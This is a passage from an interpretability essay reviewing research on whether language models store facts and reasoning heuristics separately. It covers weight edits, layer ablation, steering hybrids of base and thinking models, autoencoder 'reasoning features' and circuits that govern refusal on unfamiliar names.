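| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
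| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 101% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |
| Logical deduction about three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 108% |

The two trivia rows are the most useful comparison because they differ mainly in where the answer comes from. The model lost 13 points when it had to recall the answer and 4 points when the answer was in the prompt.

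The edited model got worse at arithmetic as well as at recalling facts. Its average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied tasks, dropped by 2.4 points, mostly because of lower scores on multi-step arithmetic and counting objects. Scores on the other 25 tasks fell by an average of 1 point.

In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model wrote out the same steps, correctly getting 80 and 160 and then setting up 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260 and the edited one 220. The edit seems to have damaged only the final addition, not the method, but this is one selected example, and Merullo and colleagues say that other answers changed more.

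Any edit that makes a model worse might damage exact tasks first, so BalancedSubnet, another method of removing memorised text, is a useful comparison. It uses examples of what the model should forget to learn which weights to switch off. It made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text than the curvature edit did, yet scores fell only to 61.0% on maths word problems and 77.9% on PopQA. General damage alone therefore doesn't explain the curvature edit's heavy losses in arithmetic and recall.

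### A line between specialised and shared

Merullo and colleagues suggest that recitation, recall and arithmetic rely heavily on specialised directions in the weights, while logic and reading rely more on shared ones. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that models do arithmetic with many narrow rules. If a rule matters only when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, slightly changing the weights behind it should barely affect the model's average loss on ordinary text.

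Before making the edit, the researchers measured how strongly different tasks activated the high- and low-curvature components. Memorised text activated the low-curvature components about 1.6 times as strongly as open-book science questions did, and the activations for simple sums were closer to those for memorised text. These measurements roughly predicted which tasks the edit would damage.

After the edit, the model's accuracy hardly changed on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell 78% from its original level on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive. The frequency ranking was approximate and came from an earlier OLMo model. Bullinaria had warned that differences in frequency and regularity can look like separate modules. Here, the edit seems to separate what the model uses often from what it uses rarely, and many facts are in the second group.

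This division differs from the one between object-level and meta-level heuristics. Subtracting two numbers and evaluating "true and not false" are both object-level, but they fall on opposite sides of it. If the edit separates heuristics by generality, it should also split the meta-level ones. "Check your answer before you give it" would probably survive, while "double-check sums with a 17 in them" might not. None of the tasks measured whether the model still picked good methods or checked its work as often, although running the edited model on a method-choice test would be easy.

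Even the line between specialised and shared components is less certain than it appears in the table. The experiment is only half of a double dissociation, since nobody removed the shared components to see whether the model could still recall facts. The spared tasks may also depend partly on attention heads, which the edit didn't change. To answer from an article, a model uses these heads to find the answer in the text and copy it.

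The original model was also close to chance on some of the logic tasks, so an edit could not have lowered its scores much. It scored 34.8% at tracking three shuffled objects, where guessing would give about 33%, and 54.0% at spotting formal fallacies, where guessing would give about 50%. The results for true-or-false expressions are more convincing because the model started well above chance.

Merullo and colleagues can't fully explain why some tasks depend more on low-curvature components, which might contain precise, sophisticated machinery instead of narrow rules or memorised items. Their estimates of the very lowest curvatures may be unreliable, though they don't think this affects the edit. They expect some of the memorised text to return with further training. A simpler edit, which ranked components by their size in the weights instead of by curvature, suppressed recitation about equally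 well, so curvature isn't the only way to find specialised components.

### Early layers and late layers

Other researchers have asked which of a model's layers handle knowledge and which handle reasoning. Layers are easy to remove or compare, but they run in sequence. If a model has to recall a fact before it can reason with it, recall will tend to happen in earlier layers, even if the network doesn't separate the two in any other way.

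In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions under two prompts. The "fast" prompt allowed only a single-letter answer. The "slow" prompt asked for long analysis, verification and backtracking. They counted accuracy under the fast prompt as knowledge and the gain from the slow prompt as reasoning. Averaged across the models, the slow prompt raised accuracy by 19 points in mathematics and lowered it by 3 points in political science.

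This subtraction doesn't isolate reasoning very well. A model that answers a sum with one letter has done some arithmetic, which the method counts as knowledge. The gain is also the difference between two effects:

gain = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

For the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, this was 13.8 − 17.7 = −3.9 points. Larger models improved mostly by changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Llama models with 1 billion weights did this to 52.6% of their right answers, compared with 7.2% for those with 70 billion, while the share of wrong answers corrected rose only from 29.4% to 38.1%. Yang and colleagues think this is partly because larger models know more and so make fewer false claims when they reason. If so, the "reasoning" score partly measures knowledge.

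To find where knowledge retrieval and reasoning happen, they compared each layer's activations under the fast and slow prompts in two of the models, looking only at the words of the question. The activations were similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. They concluded that knowledge retrieval is mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But the models hadn't written any reasoning at that point, and the divergence may only reflect the different instructions. A small difference between two prompts can also grow from layer to layer, whatever the prompts are about.

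This comparison bears more directly on meta-level heuristics than most, because the slow prompt is largely advice about how to reason. The higher layers may well carry some trace of which approach the model is about to take. That trace would let us distinguish the two approaches, but it wouldn't show that they are stored separately.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) intervened more directly in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* by removing layers one at a time. On a task that involved looking up the value paired with a given key, removing one of the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the score by up to 80 points, while removing a later one made almost no difference. On maths word problems, removing certain layers of Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, lowered the score by more than 50 points. They conclude that retrieval and knowledge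 depend on early layers, and reasoning on middle and deep ones.

However, the way they scored the answers could account for much of this contrast. Song and colleagues scored the model in two ways on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. When the model only had to rate how likely each possible answer was, almost all the damage came from removing the earliest layers. When it had to write an answer, removing middle and deep layers also did substantial damage. The questions were the same, so the difference came from the scoring.

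The lookup task used the first kind of scoring and the word problems used the second. Song and colleagues also tested multiple-choice maths with the first kind. Removing a layer of Llama lowered the score by at most 8 points, and the drops came mainly from early layers and to some extent from middle ones. Maths therefore seemed to need deep layers mostly when the model had to write. A model with a layer missing has many more chances to go wrong when it writes a long answer, so a deep layer might matter for writing coherent text of any kind.

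Removing certain attention heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B lowered its score on the word problems by about 60 points, and Song and colleagues call them reasoning heads. But layer 35 is the model's last, and damage there can disrupt any kind of output. Showing that these heads are specific to reasoning would require checking that, without them, the model can still write something that needs no reasoning, such as a list of capitals.

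Llama doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. When it wrote out its reasoning for the word problems, the early and middle layers mattered most, and the deep ones mainly stabilised the result. The same was true of a version trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model. Song and colleagues also put the original model's attention output weights back into the trained version, one layer at a time. Performance fell by at most 6 points, and the losses came from restoring early and middle layers. In Llama, at least, the benefit of learning to reason doesn't seem to be concentrated in the deep layers.

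Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, are more cautious about linking functions to layers. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on the questions from 24 test sets and measured what share of each layer's activations were close to zero. In the lower layers, this share differed between test sets, but not according to whether they required mostly knowledge or mostly reasoning. The differences depended heavily on how the questions ended. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every question reduced them and largely reshuffled the ranking of the test sets.

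Wang and colleagues also trained probes to predict the right option before the model answered. On two sets of factual questions, the probes became more accurate through the middle and late layers of all three models. On a logic set and a maths set, the probes for two of the models did little better than always guessing the most common option, and those for Qwen did moderately better. The contrast remained when the researchers swapped the prompts for the two kinds of question.

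A sensible explanation is that a model can often retrieve a fact while it reads the question, but has to work out a harder answer by writing. The probes only show when the answer becomes easy to read from the model's activations. Wang and colleagues didn't remove or patch anything to test which information the model used.

Their result fits poorly with the idea that only the early layers handle knowledge. So does the curvature experiment, where an edit to layers 23 to 25 of 32 damaged recall. The early layers might hold facts that later layers extract and turn into an answer, in which case damage at either stage would cause errors. Recall would then be spread over much of the network's depth, and no single layer would separate knowledge from reasoning.

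Both prompt-based comparisons, by Yang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, found that larger models in a family improved more steadily in knowledge than in reasoning. That would make sense if each new fact takes up some weights of its own, while a reasoning procedure, once learned, can be used on many problems. But larger models may also have been trained differently, and a model that already gets most answers right from memory has fewer errors for reasoning to correct.

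### Tracing answers to training documents

Facts and reasoning might also differ in which training documents a model needs to learn them. Researchers can estimate a document's influence on a model's answer by estimating how the answer would change if that document had counted slightly more in training. The helpful documents for a question about a capital city should be those that mention the city, whereas the answer to a maths problem may not appear anywhere in the training data.

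*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in LLMs* (Ruis et al., 2024) found that the influential documents for reasoning tasks often showed how to reach a solution, for example with a formula or code. This is evidence against the view that models solve such problems only by looking up stored answers. A document that works through one problem can help a model solve a similar one with different numbers.

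Influence describes which training documents a heuristic came from, so it doesn't show whether facts and procedures are stored in different places. Training on every document adjusts the same weights. Two heuristics can share a component even if they came from different documents, and heuristics learned from a single document can use different components. For example, a model might learn from a worked solution to 17 × 24 both that 6 × 17 is 102 and that splitting a product can help.

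The curvature experiment even seems to group mathematics with facts, since arithmetic performance fell along with factual recall. The two findings are compatible if a model learns from worked examples which steps to take but carries out each step with narrow rules, as in the problem about sheep. A formula is still an object-level procedure. A document explaining when to give up on one formula and try another would be closer to a source of meta-level heuristics, and it would be worth tracing answers to such documents separately.

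Training a model on abstract sequences before ordinary text gives more direct evidence that it can learn a procedure without the facts. *Procedural Pretraining* describes doing this with sequences such as strings of balanced brackets. This raised accuracy from 10% to 98% on a test of finding one item in a long context. Brackets contain no information about the world, so whatever the model learned from them must also apply to other content. However, matching brackets is an operation that works on any content, not a heuristic about how to reason.

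## Does training a model to reason teach new steps or when to take them?

A thinking model starts as a base model, so comparing the two should show what the extra training added. The training may have taught the model steps it couldn't take before, such as going back to check a result, or perhaps the base model could already take those steps and only had to learn when to take them. The second possibility would suggest that training can change a network's meta-level heuristics without changing much else.

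The answer may depend on the kind of training. Reinforcement learning makes a model's own successful solutions more likely, so it can only reward what the model already writes occasionally. Distillation trains the model to imitate the solutions of a stronger thinking model, which can include steps that are new to the model being trained.

### Sorting sentences into kinds of step

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) compares nine thinking models with their base models. Four are Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, trained with reinforcement learning. Another four were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained first to imitate worked examples and then with reinforcement learning.

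To find out what steps each thinking model takes, the researchers collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning on exam questions from many subjects. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. They tried 5 to 50 features and settled on 5 to 15 for each model. A typical autoencoder has tens of thousands, and using so few forces it to sort the sentences into broad groups.

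A language model then read examples from each group and gave the group a title. The ten titles for ORZ-7B include "Listing Given Data", "Recalling Standard Equations", "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Stepwise Analysis", which covers sentences such as "Let's break down the question".

These titles may make the groups sound more like kinds of reasoning than they are, because the language model that wrote them was asked for the sentences' "cognitive function". A person also labelled 15 groups for ORZ-7B without seeing the titles. The two sets of labels matched for 8 groups, partly matched for 6 and disagreed for 1. Where they differed, the person tended to describe the subject matter, for example calling a group "Calculate physical properties" when the language model had called it "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues take the overall agreement as strong support for the titles.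 But some titles also name a subject, such as "Recalling Legal Doctrines" for ORZ-32B, so the autoencoders seem to have sorted sentences partly by subject and partly by function.

Autoencoders can find different features each time they are trained, so the researchers trained one for ORZ-7B five times with different random seeds. On average, 93.3% of its 15 features had a match in another run, with a similarity above 0.7. Most long feature lists do much worse on this test. However, the check used a different layer and a longer feature list than the main experiment. An appendix also reports that the features within a single list were generally very similar to one another, with values near 1. If that was true of these five lists, a feature could easily pass the test by matching the wrong feature in another run.

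### How the hybrid writes one token

The researchers next made a steering vector for each kind of step. They ran the base model on the thinking model's solutions and found every token (a word or word fragment) where the base model would have produced a different one. The autoencoder identified the kind of step from the thinking model's activations at that point. Training then adjusted the vector for that step so that adding it to the base model's activations made the thinking model's token more likely. A small separate network learned how strongly to apply the vector.

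The hybrid model uses these vectors to write new solutions. Suppose that a hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and ORZ-32B has to answer "What is 17 × 24?" The details here are invented, but it would produce its first token like this:

1. Both models read the question. The base model would begin with a number, and the thinking model would begin with "Let". If they had agreed, the hybrid would have written their shared choice and moved on.
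2. Because they disagree, the autoencoder reads the thinking model's activations. Its most active feature is "Problem Decomposition".
3. The small network reads the base model's activations and chooses a strength of 10.
4. The hybrid adds 10 times the "Problem Decomposition" vector to the base model's activations, a little over a third of the way through its layers.
5. The base model's remaining layers finish the calculation, and the hybrid writes the token that now comes out on top. This will often be "Let", but it doesn't have to be.

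Both models then read the question and "Let". If they both predict "'s", the hybrid writes that without any steering.

Venhoff and colleagues call the steps "mechanisms" and the rule for choosing between them a "heuristic". By Lang's test, this rule is meta-level if the steps are themselves heuristics, because it then takes in a problem and returns a heuristic. The hybrid takes its steps from the base model and its rule from the thinking model. If it does nearly as well as the thinking model, the base model probably already had the necessary steps.

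### What the nine hybrids recovered

The researchers measured how much of the gap between the base model and the thinking model each hybrid closed:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, its hybrid with ORZ-32B scored 81.8%, and ORZ-32B scored 95.8%. The hybrid gained 20.7 of the 34.7 points separating Qwen2.5-32B from ORZ-32B, or about 60%. The last set in the table contains 1,000 further problems from the same collection as MATH500.

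| Thinking model | Training | MATH500 scores: base, hybrid, thinking (%) | Recovered: GSM8K (%) | Recovered: MATH500 (%) | Recovered: further problems (%) | Tokens steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 27.3, 36.2, 36.6 | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 | 5.3–7.1 |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 39.1, 55.2, 58.6 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 | 4.9–8.8 |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 63.9, 75.7, 87.6 | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 5.9–6.9 |
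| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 61.1, 81.8, 95.8 | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 11.5–12.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Imitation | 66.5, 68.1, 93.4 | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 | 12.0–15.8 |
| R1-Distill-8B | Imitation | 32.3, 33.1, 94.0 | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 | 12.5–17.6 |
| R1-Distill-14B | Imitation | 63.4, 69.5, 97.0 | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 | 12.9–15.0 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0, 66.4, 97.5 | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.3–23.7 |
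| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9, 66.3, 98.3 | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 22.0–28.6 |

For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the models trained by imitation, but that figure includes QwQ-32B. The average for the four purely distilled models is 8.5%.

The hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the share differed between small and large models. For the two smallest ORZ models, it was at least 71% on every set. For the two larger ones, the hybrids recovered most of the gain on GSM8K's word problems but only 49% to 60% on the harder sets.

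The fairest comparison is between the three thinking models that came from Qwen2.5-32B. The hybrid with ORZ-32B recovered 49% to 94% of the gap, compared with 12% to 32% for the hybrids with the other two. The vectors for the ORZ models were also better at making the base model predict the thinking model's tokens, which Venhoff and colleagues count as independent evidence of the same difference. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while imitation also teaches new steps or substantially changes the old ones. Among the distilled models, the larger hybrids recovered more, which they suggest is because larger base models already have more of the teacher's steps.

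Recovery might instead depend on how far training moved the model from its starting point. The distilled models usually disagreed with their base models on more tokens, so their hybrids had more differences to make up for. But disagreement doesn't fully explain recovery. On MATH500, the researchers steered about 12% of tokens for both R1-Distill-1.5B and ORZ-32B, yet the R1-Distill-1.5B hybrid recovered 6% of the gap and the ORZ-32B hybrid recovered 60%.

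Venhoff and colleagues accept that the low recovery for imitation could also come from the method. They argue that the steering vectors must be responsible, because both kinds of thinking model performed about equally well and gave lists of steps of similar quality. R1-Distill-14B seems to weaken this argument. Its autoencoder had only five features, and on MATH500 the hybrid applied the "Problem Restatement" vector to 82% of the steered tokens. A rule that nearly always selects the same step gives little guidance on when to calculate or check, so the hybrid might have recovered more with a better list.

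### Does the hybrid borrow only timing?

As the hybrid writes, the thinking model reads every token so far, predicts the next one, and triggers steering whenever its prediction differs from the base model's. The thinking model could therefore be contributing more than the timing of each step.

Suppose the hybrid has written "17 × 24 =" and the base model slightly prefers 398 to 408. The thinking model predicts 408, and because the two disagree, the hybrid applies its "Performing Calculations" vector. This vector is the same for every calculation and contains nothing about 408. But the hybrid applies it just as the base model is about to make a mistake, when even a small push could make 408 the top prediction. If the base model had preferred 408, the hybrid would not have applied the vector. The thinking model is therefore also identifying the base model's errors, which it can do only because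 it has calculated the answer.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors, applied so rarely, can't carry enough information to produce correct answers. This doesn't seem strictly true, because a hybrid that steers 30 tokens and chooses among 10 vectors each time could receive up to 30 × log₂ 10, or about 100 bits, while a three-digit answer takes only about 10. But it is hard to see how the models would have learned a code for passing answers, so the marking of errors is the more realistic concern.

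The controls address part of this concern. The researchers changed one or more parts of the hybrids for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B and averaged the results over GSM8K and MATH500:

| Version of the hybrid | Share of the gap recovered by the two hybrids |
|---|---|
| Complete | About 77% for both |
| Random choice of step, with the learned vectors | 20% to 28% |
| Correct choice of step, with random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
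| Random vectors and random choice of step | −8% and −1% |
| Steering at random tokens | −8% for ORZ-1.5B and 28% for ORZ-32B |

Pushing the base model in a random direction at the right moment made it worse, so marking errors isn't enough without the learned directions. The choice of step also matters a lot, because the learned vectors recovered much less when the hybrid picked among them at random.

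The distilled models provide another control, though Venhoff and colleagues don't present them as one. Hybrids built with these models also steer when the two models disagree, and do so more often, yet they recover little of the performance gap. If steering helped mainly because disagreement marks errors, these hybrids should have gained more. Still, many of their disagreements may have been about style, such as whether to begin with "Okay, so", and steering at those points wouldn't correct a calculation.

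None of the controls stops the thinking model from working on the problem. An experiment could do so by training a small classifier to choose each step from the base model's activations, then running the hybrid without the thinking model. If the hybrid kept most of its gains, the case that training teaches when to take steps would be much stronger. If it lost them, choosing when to take a step might depend on how the thinking model works through the problem, including its object-level calculations.

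### Steps that are already about reasoning

Even a perfect hybrid wouldn't separate object-level heuristics from meta-level ones. The list of reasoning steps for R1-Distill-8B includes "Self-Checking", for sentences such as "Wait, hold on, is that correct?", and "Procedural Step Planning", for sentences that state what to do next. The hybrid treats these meta-level steps the same way as "Arithmetic Computation". Venhoff and colleagues give checking, backtracking and setting a subgoal as examples of mechanisms.

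So "when to check" is a rule about using another meta-level heuristic. The experiment separates a set of steps from the choice among them, and both include heuristics about reasoning. For the ORZ models, it suggests that training can improve the choice without adding many new steps. The two can therefore be adjusted partly separately, though nobody tried changing the steps while leaving the choice alone.

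Most of the distilled models' lists contain a group for checking or expressing doubt, while the ORZ lists have groups for planning and for weighing up options but none specifically for checking. This difference could help explain why imitation gave worse results. Imitation may have taught the distilled models to depend on a habit of self-correction that a single fixed vector can't easily produce in the base model.

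Yet a steered model can check its work even when none of the vectors is named for checking. In one problem, the task was to find the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| given that ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B got it wrong. Its hybrid with ORZ-32B first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer of 17. The steering used six vectors, with titles such as "Performing Calculations" and "Generating Candidate Answers". Either the base model could check its work once it was writing a careful solution, or the vectors do more than their titles suggest.

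### A signal that only the thinking model acts on

Backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, is a good test of whether a step is new. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied it in Llama 3.1 8B and the thinking model made from it by imitation training. The table lists this pair as R1-Distill-8B, for which the hybrid recovered almost nothing.

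The researchers collected 300 reasoning texts from the thinking model and had another language model mark where the reasoning backtracked. They then ran the texts through the base model, averaged its activations at tokens shortly before each backtrack, and subtracted the average over the full texts to get a direction. The direction worked best when they took it from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence, so it seems to reflect something that leads up to backtracking.

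Adding this direction to the thinking model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, which Ward and colleagues used as their measure of backtracking. A direction from the thinking model's own activations was fairly similar to the first (0.74) and worked about as well. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

The base model therefore already had a signal that could trigger backtracking, but it didn't backtrack in response. Training seems to have connected the existing signal to a new response. That isn't clearly either learning a new step or learning when to take an old one. If the signal represents something like "this approach isn't working", then the base model could already detect when to backtrack and had to learn how to respond.

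It is unclear what the signal represents. It was present in many parts of the text and didn't reliably predict when the model would backtrack, and the direction worked only at moderate strengths. Ward and colleagues suggest that the thinking model may combine several such signals, each a rough heuristic for when to backtrack. They also checked that the direction didn't simply make the model write "wait". The base model's direction, taken from layer 10, didn't directly raise the output scores of "wait" or "but", and it had a much larger effect than directions for making deductions or setting up a problem. But random noise also made the thinking model write "wait" more often, perhaps because disturbing a model's reasoning gives it something to correct.

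The results come from one pair of models, so they show that reasoning training can reuse an old signal, but not how often it does. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) takes a broader approach to the same pair, training an autoencoder on both models' activations together, picking out the features that most affect whether the model writes "wait", and then steering with them.

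### Reinforcement learning without new timing rules

If thinking models learn when to take each step, it is surprising that they can gain so much from a fixed change. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors while keeping the original model's weights fixed. Their method adds one vector at each layer, and each layer's vector is the same for every token of every problem. Work from 2025 had shown that such vectors could match ordinary training, and Sinii and colleagues investigated why.

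On six sets of maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% when it sampled its tokens and 24.8% when it always chose the most likely one. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its score to 43.8%, and training only the vectors raised it to 42.9%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 26.4% and 25.8% with the same two methods, respectively. Training just one vector, at one of the middle layers, raised Qwen's score to about 40%.

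A fixed vector can't contain a rule such as "check after a long calculation", so any such rule has to come from the model's original weights. This suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B may already have encoded when to take many of its steps, as well as how to take them, and that it mostly needed to be steered towards working carefully.

A steering vector that adds the same amount everywhere can still affect when a model takes a reasoning step. Suppose a neuron starts a check whenever a signal for doubt goes above 5. If the vector adds 2 to the signal everywhere, the check will start whenever the original signal goes above 3. The model now checks more often, mainly when there is some reason for doubt. In this example, training has effectively lowered the threshold of an existing heuristic without adding a new one.

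Some of the improvement came simply from how the answer began. A vector at Qwen's last layer worked mostly by making the model start its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" themselves without changing the model, its accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. With Llama the word was "Step", and the effect was smaller. The vector one layer earlier did more in both models. In Qwen, it also made the model more likely to use words about the process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and the symbols that begin comments in code.

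The gap in the hybrid experiment may partly reflect a difference in prompts. Venhoff and colleagues told the thinking models to reason step by step, but gave the base and hybrid models only the question and "A:" so that any reasoning would come from the steering. A base model that answers at once may score badly because nothing prompted it to write out its work. Part of the 76% could therefore come from getting the model to start a proper solution, which one well-chosen word might also do. Running the base models with the thinking models' instructions would show how large that part is.

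The trained vectors also worked in some related models. Sinii and colleagues added the vectors trained for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to the instruction-tuned version, which gained 74% as much as it did from its own vectors. For the smaller of two Qwen families, the figure was 94%. Other transfers did much worse, and vectors from the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the instruction-tuned version's score. Something about how to approach a problem therefore partly transfers between models, though all the tests were in mathematics, where a habit of writing out calculations helps with almost every problem.

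### Do "reasoning features" detect reasoning or the word "wait"?

Much of this evidence depends on labels such as "Self-Checking", but a feature with that label may only be responding to certain words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using ordinary autoencoders with many features. Researchers often identify "reasoning features" by looking for those that are more active on written reasoning than on other text. But written reasoning also contains more phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so this comparison can't show whether a feature responds to the reasoning or to the vocabulary.

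A simple calculation shows why an autoencoder might pick up vocabulary more readily than reasoning. Ma and colleagues treat the activations during reasoning as the sum of a fixed part that comes with a word such as "wait" and a part that varies with how the model phrases and organises its reasoning. Training penalises the autoencoder for every feature it uses. In their simplified model, this penalty lowers each feature's activation by a set amount, say 0.2, and reduces any smaller activation to zero.

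Suppose the fixed part has a size of 1 in a single direction. The penalty reduces it by 0.2, to 0.8. Now suppose the varying part has the same overall size but is spread evenly over 100 directions. Its size in each direction is only 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1, so the penalty removes all of it. The autoencoder keeps the fixed part, which is the sign of reasoning, and loses the varying part, even though both were equally strong. A real autoencoder is more complicated, and Ma and colleagues use this model only to explain why the problem might arise.

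The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts. Each used the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of these features became noticeably more active when a few of the words that most activated each one were inserted into web text that contained no reasoning.

For each feature that passed this test, Ma and colleagues had a language model guess what the feature detected. The model then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that it should not. Many features responded to phrases such as "I need to figure out" or "We are given". None of the 248 features the researchers examined this way met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

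Ma and colleagues amplified the top three features in one Gemma model, but this didn't improve its reasoning either. On competition maths problems, amplifying one feature left accuracy unchanged at 26.7%, and amplifying the others lowered it to 20.0% and 10.0%. All three lowered accuracy on difficult science questions.

The definition of a genuine reasoning feature is very strict. The feature must respond to reasoning in any wording and ignore the same phrases when they appear without reasoning. It would help to know how many less controversial features, such as one for the French Revolution, would pass equally adversarial tests. Ma and colleagues also accept that a network could spread its representation of reasoning over many features, or mix it with the words that usually accompany reasoning. Their results are a good reason to distrust individual features labelled "reasoning", but they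 don't show that the network has no internal representation of reasoning.

The difference between a word and a step is also less clear when the model is writing. A feature that makes it write "wait" may cause real checking, because the model must then continue a text in which someone has just had second thoughts. Starting Qwen's answers with "To" improved its mathematics in much the same way. A feature that detects something shallow can therefore still have a large effect on the reasoning that follows.

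The steering vectors in the hybrids avoid part of the problem, because training selected them for their effect on what the base model wrote. The rule for choosing between them is more vulnerable, since it relies on an autoencoder whose groups often share stock phrases. A researcher could test the rule by rewording the hybrid's partial solution without changing its meaning and checking whether the rule still picks the same next step.

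## Do networks monitor what they know?

Monitoring is probably the clearest candidate for a meta-level function, because it concerns the network's own state. The other two jobs of meta-level heuristics, choosing a method and generating a new one, are harder to separate from the subject matter. A rule about which method suits 17 × 24, for instance, is partly a rule about numbers. But "I can recall the capital of Australia" may be true of one network and false of another, even though the capital is Canberra whichever network is answering.

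One test for monitoring is to give the same question to two networks that know different things. A part that monitors knowledge should respond differently in each, while a rule about the world, such as "people rarely write about this town", should respond the same way in both. But that rule would also usually be right about whether a network knows the answer, since networks know little about towns that people rarely mention. Most of the evidence for monitoring could also be explained by rules like this one.

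### Known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for features that track whether a language model knows about a person or thing. The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest.

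They then used sparse autoencoders to examine the activations at the last token of each name. A feature scored well if it was active on many known names and few unknown ones, or the reverse. For example, a feature active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 85 points. To find features that weren't specific to one category, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the four.

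The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four categories. In the smaller model, one was active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

These features also affected what the model did. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the "unknown" direction to its activations, it refused to answer almost all of them, and it even refused a question about a famous basketball player. It refused much less often when they changed its weights so that no part of the model could write in that direction. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player. The added directions were about twice as large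 as the activations, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models they tried.

The features came from the base model, which had no training in when to refuse. Later training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response, much as it did with backtracking.

The signal may monitor what the model knows, but it also affects recall. To retrieve a fact, the model uses attention heads that carry information from the name to the end of the prompt. Adding the "unknown" direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew it, and adding the "known" direction made them attend more.

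### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outside the chat format, the model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This is reasonable as text prediction, since the name of a sport probably comes next. In a chat, the model's output was an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of him.

A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that respond to any chat prompt activate this group, so the model refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default when a name appears, strengthen the refusal. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features related to him activated a group of "known answer" features. These suppressed the refusal, and the model answered "Basketball".

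Turning on the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it answer with words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

The same circuit can produce a confident false answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Their explanation goes roughly like this:

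1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features.
2. The model recognises Karpathy's name, which activates some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's name did.
3. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model can't recall any of his papers.
4. With the refusal gone, the model has to write a title.
5. It knows that Karpathy works on deep learning, so a famous deep learning paper is a plausible guess.

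Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made the model refuse. Without any intervention, it also refused to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, and none of the "known answer" features were active.

The account is incomplete. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong to have an interesting effect.

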